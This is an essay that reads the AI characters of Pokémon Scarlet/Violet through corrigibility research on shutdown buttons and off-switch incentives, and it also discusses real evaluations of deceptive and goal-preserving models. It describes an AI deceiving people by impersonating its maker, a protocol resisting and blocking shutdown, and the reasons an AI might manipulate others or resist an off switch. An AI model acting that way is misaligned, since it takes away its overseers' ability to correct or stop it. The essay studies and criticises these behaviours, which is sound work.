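*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it accepts or helps with correction, including shutdown, and sets out four minimum requirements. All four refer to the system's programmers, but the only known programmer in the Zero Lab is dead, so the table lists them more loosely, as duties to the people trying to stop the machine.

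| Condition | AI professor | Paradise Protection Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | Assists, except when the system overrides it | Fights the player |
| Do not manipulate or deceive | Poses as its maker to recruit people | Threatens people openly |
| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | Reports the first override and the reboot, but does not know about the protocol | Reports nothing and defends the machine against its off switch |
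| Preserve people's ability to correct or shut down the system | Leaves so that the machine stays off, but puts itself out of reach | Locks the player's Poké Balls |

The AI professor does best on the first condition. It explains where to put the book and asks the player to defeat it. But it then fights as hard as it can. An engineer would have to count that against it, because anyone who tries to use the off switch has to deal with the whole robot, not only the part that wants to help.

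The protocol does better on the second condition because it is at least open about its threats, while the AI professor spends most of the game pretending to be someone else. Strictly, the condition only forbids lying to programmers, but the reason for it applies here too, since people can't make a sensible decision about a shutdown if the machine controls what they know.

The AI professor's farewell raises a problem for the fourth condition. Leaving keeps the time machine off, which everyone in the room wants. But it also sends a robot with what it calls "the most sophisticated technology ever conceived" to an era where nobody from Paldea can correct it or switch it off. The game treats this as a happy ending for the AI professor, although the creatures of that era have no say in it.

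Soares and colleagues also tried to write down a goal that would make a machine corrigible, using a simple model with a shutdown button. The machine pursues its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and gets a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. The size of that reward is hard to set. If carrying on is worth 10 to the machine and shutting down is worth 3, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 50, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and if it can't press the button itself, it might do something harmful to make people press it. Setting the two values equal removes both incentives in the simplest version, but it also leaves the machine with no particular reason to keep the button working.

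The AI professor is a mild case of an AI that wants its shutdown button pressed too much. It can't stop the time machine without help, so it lures four schoolchildren into a crater full of dangerous animals. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, partly because such an AI would simply press its own off-button. That argument assumes the AI can reach the button, which the AI professor can't. The professor also isn't trying to end its own existence, since it is glad to have somewhere else to go.

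### What certainty does to an off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the machine unsure of its goal. In their model, a robot tries to do what is good for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can carry out a planned action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by telling the human its plan and letting them decide whether to use the off switch.

Suppose the action is to keep the time machine running. With made-up numbers, the program assigns a 60% chance to this being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance to it being worth −20, because the creatures would wreck the ecosystem. Keeping it running regardless is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. A well-informed human would stop the machine only in the bad case, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, the best of the three options.

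Now suppose the program is certain that the machine is worth +10. It gets 10 whether it goes ahead or defers to a human who never makes a mistake, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human wrongly switches the machine off 5% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.5.

| Choice | Program that is unsure | Program certain of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine running regardless | −2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
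| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time | 5.3 | 9.5 |

The bottom row shows how much the program's confidence matters. The same unreliable human is well worth consulting for the program that is unsure, and a nuisance to the one that is certain. (The 5.3 assumes that the human is also wrong 5% of the time in the bad case, and lets the machine run.)

An AI is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't. The voice in the first battle treats the player much like that toddler. It repeatedly calls them "child" and asks whether they actually understand the weaknesses of ancient Pokémon. But the player understands them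 well enough to win, and has been told about the danger to Paldea.

The AI professor doesn't really defer to the player. It has already decided that the machine must stop, so the player's refusal in the elevator changes nothing. It needs the player's physical help and Pokémon more than their opinion. A robot that is sure its action would do harm has little reason to ask a human, who might wrongly let it go ahead.

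Making the protocol less certain might not have been enough to change its behaviour. Its goals would also have had to include the welfare of the people of Paldea. In the model, the robot can learn from an attempt to switch it off because the person making the attempt is the person it serves. If the protocol serves only the original professor, it learns very little about what the professor would have wanted when a stranger uses the professor's ID to shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a shutdown that carries no such information to a lightning strike.

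### Resistance that somebody wrote

The story is right that a goal can outlast the person who set it. Omohundro's chess robot would keep playing even if its owner died or lost interest in chess. The time machine is an even simpler case, since it keeps fetching creatures without any reasoning.

The story also accurately shows that trouble may appear only when someone tries to intervene. The AI professor is polite and helpful for the whole game, and the defences around the pedestal do nothing until the player uses the book. Someone who had watched the laboratory for months on ordinary days could have concluded that a shutdown would be safe.

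The AI professor's good intentions make the problem harder to see. It sincerely wants the shutdown and truthfully describes the one override it knows about, but it is wrong about how many defences there are. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible system to preserve people's control even when it creates new subsystems, because a cooperative part is of limited use if another part can take over. Similarly, even a chatbot's sincere answer about whether it would accept being switched off may be a poor guide to what the system would do.

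The story is much less useful for explaining why an AI would resist shutdown. The original professor wrote the protocol on purpose, to protect a project that others might want to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention critics who argue that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it with an instinct for self-preservation. The plot fits that argument well. A player could reasonably conclude that the danger is a selfish scientist, and that a kinder one would have left the protocol out.

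The theory is worrying because an AI might resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot told only to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to protect itself. If the original professor had built a highly capable AI with the single goal of filling Paldea with ancient Pokémon, and had left out the protocol, the AI would still have had a reason to create a similar one.

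A machine reasoning about how to stay on would have looked for the gap in the Poké Ball Lock System before the player found it, and would probably have invented a better defense. The protocol is therefore closer to a booby trap than to the agents in research on the shutdown problem, although the robot it controls can plan well enough in a battle.

The remedies are different too. Soares and colleagues compare adding restraints to a badly designed AI to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. They would rather fix the toaster, and think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't. The AI professor, by contrast, is unable to cooperate even though it wants to, which makes it sympathetic and allows it to warn the player. A machine that wanted to resist would have a reason to keep quiet, or to persuade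 its programmers that its goals were already the ones they intended.

Resistance that people deliberately build into AI systems is still worth worrying about, because some of the people who give these systems goals will be as single-minded as Sada or Turo. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reports that the goals in a model's instructions significantly influence how deceptively it behaves. The game is a reasonable warning about such people, but it is less useful for understanding machines that resist without being told to.

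### Who can order a shutdown

If a corrigible system has to obey only its programmers, then the protocol looks loyal and the AI professor looks rebellious. The protocol does what its maker built it to do when it resists a student who arrives with a dead person's ID. The AI professor has decided that its maker was wrong and recruits strangers to destroy its maker's life's work.

A corrigible system must do more than follow an old instruction. It must also accept that its programmer may have made a mistake and may want to change something. If the system would have attacked even its own maker for trying to stop the machine, it wasn't corrigible, because it put the maker's original goal above the maker's later wishes.

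Once the original professor is dead, someone else has to be able to decide on a shutdown. Arven has a claim as the professor's son. Clavell runs the academy and is responsible for the students whom the AI professor wants to send into the crater. The people of Paldea have perhaps the best claim, because they would live with the damage. The AI professor uses Clavell only to reach the player, who has Koraidon or Miraidon and can win a battle. These things qualify the player to carry out a shutdown, but they don't give the player the right to order one.

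A more corrigible AI professor could have told Clavell everything at the start and let him and others decide what to do. This might have gone badly, because he might not have believed it, or he might have sent people who lost to the first override while more creatures got through the barrier. The AI professor knows more about the time machine than anyone alive, and its plan would leave it with less power in Paldea, so it isn't a typical example of an AI seizing control.

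The AI professor's reasoning would be dangerous in a machine with worse judgement, though. It concludes that its maker's wishes will hurt other people, and that this justifies deceiving anyone whose help it needs. The game makes the deception easy to forgive because nobody disputes the prediction about the ecosystem and the plan works. An AI that was wrong about the danger could be just as confident and act the same way.

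### Real AI systems

Developers are now writing down how their models should respond to shutdown. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown, and to count any breach as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The draft is 37 pages long and is meant for models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft asked for public comments before using the draft in training, so it is better evidence of what the company wants than of how its models behave.

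The AI professor could easily agree to the rule about shutdown and would still attack the player a few minutes later. A code of conduct like this helps only if training makes it govern the whole system, including the parts that the conversational persona can't report on.

The AI professor might object to another part of the draft, in which Microsoft states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, according to BNN Bloomberg. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status. If the AI professor is a person, sending it away forever does it a harm that Microsoft's draft would not account for, even if the time machine still has to stop.

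Training can also produce reasoning that nobody asked for. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe a language model that occasionally considers how its actions might affect later versions of itself through training. It seems to be protecting goals that it infers its developers want, but the same reasoning could help a model to keep bad ones. Although this is some way from refusing to be switched off, it is closer to Omohundro's argument than the protocol is, because the model considers the future of its goals unprompted.

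Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. They can only guess, because there is no note like the one about the Poké Ball Lock System to show who added the behaviour and why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. In Paldea, the cause is one person's decision, which the player can read about in the journals.

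Goals may also last longer than their authors intended in less dramatic ways. AI companies present their rules for models as provisional, and OpenAI says its own look up to three months ahead. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will still have a large influence on later and more powerful ones. The original professor wanted the dream to last and built defences around it, while these developers could end up with lasting goals that they had meant to revise.
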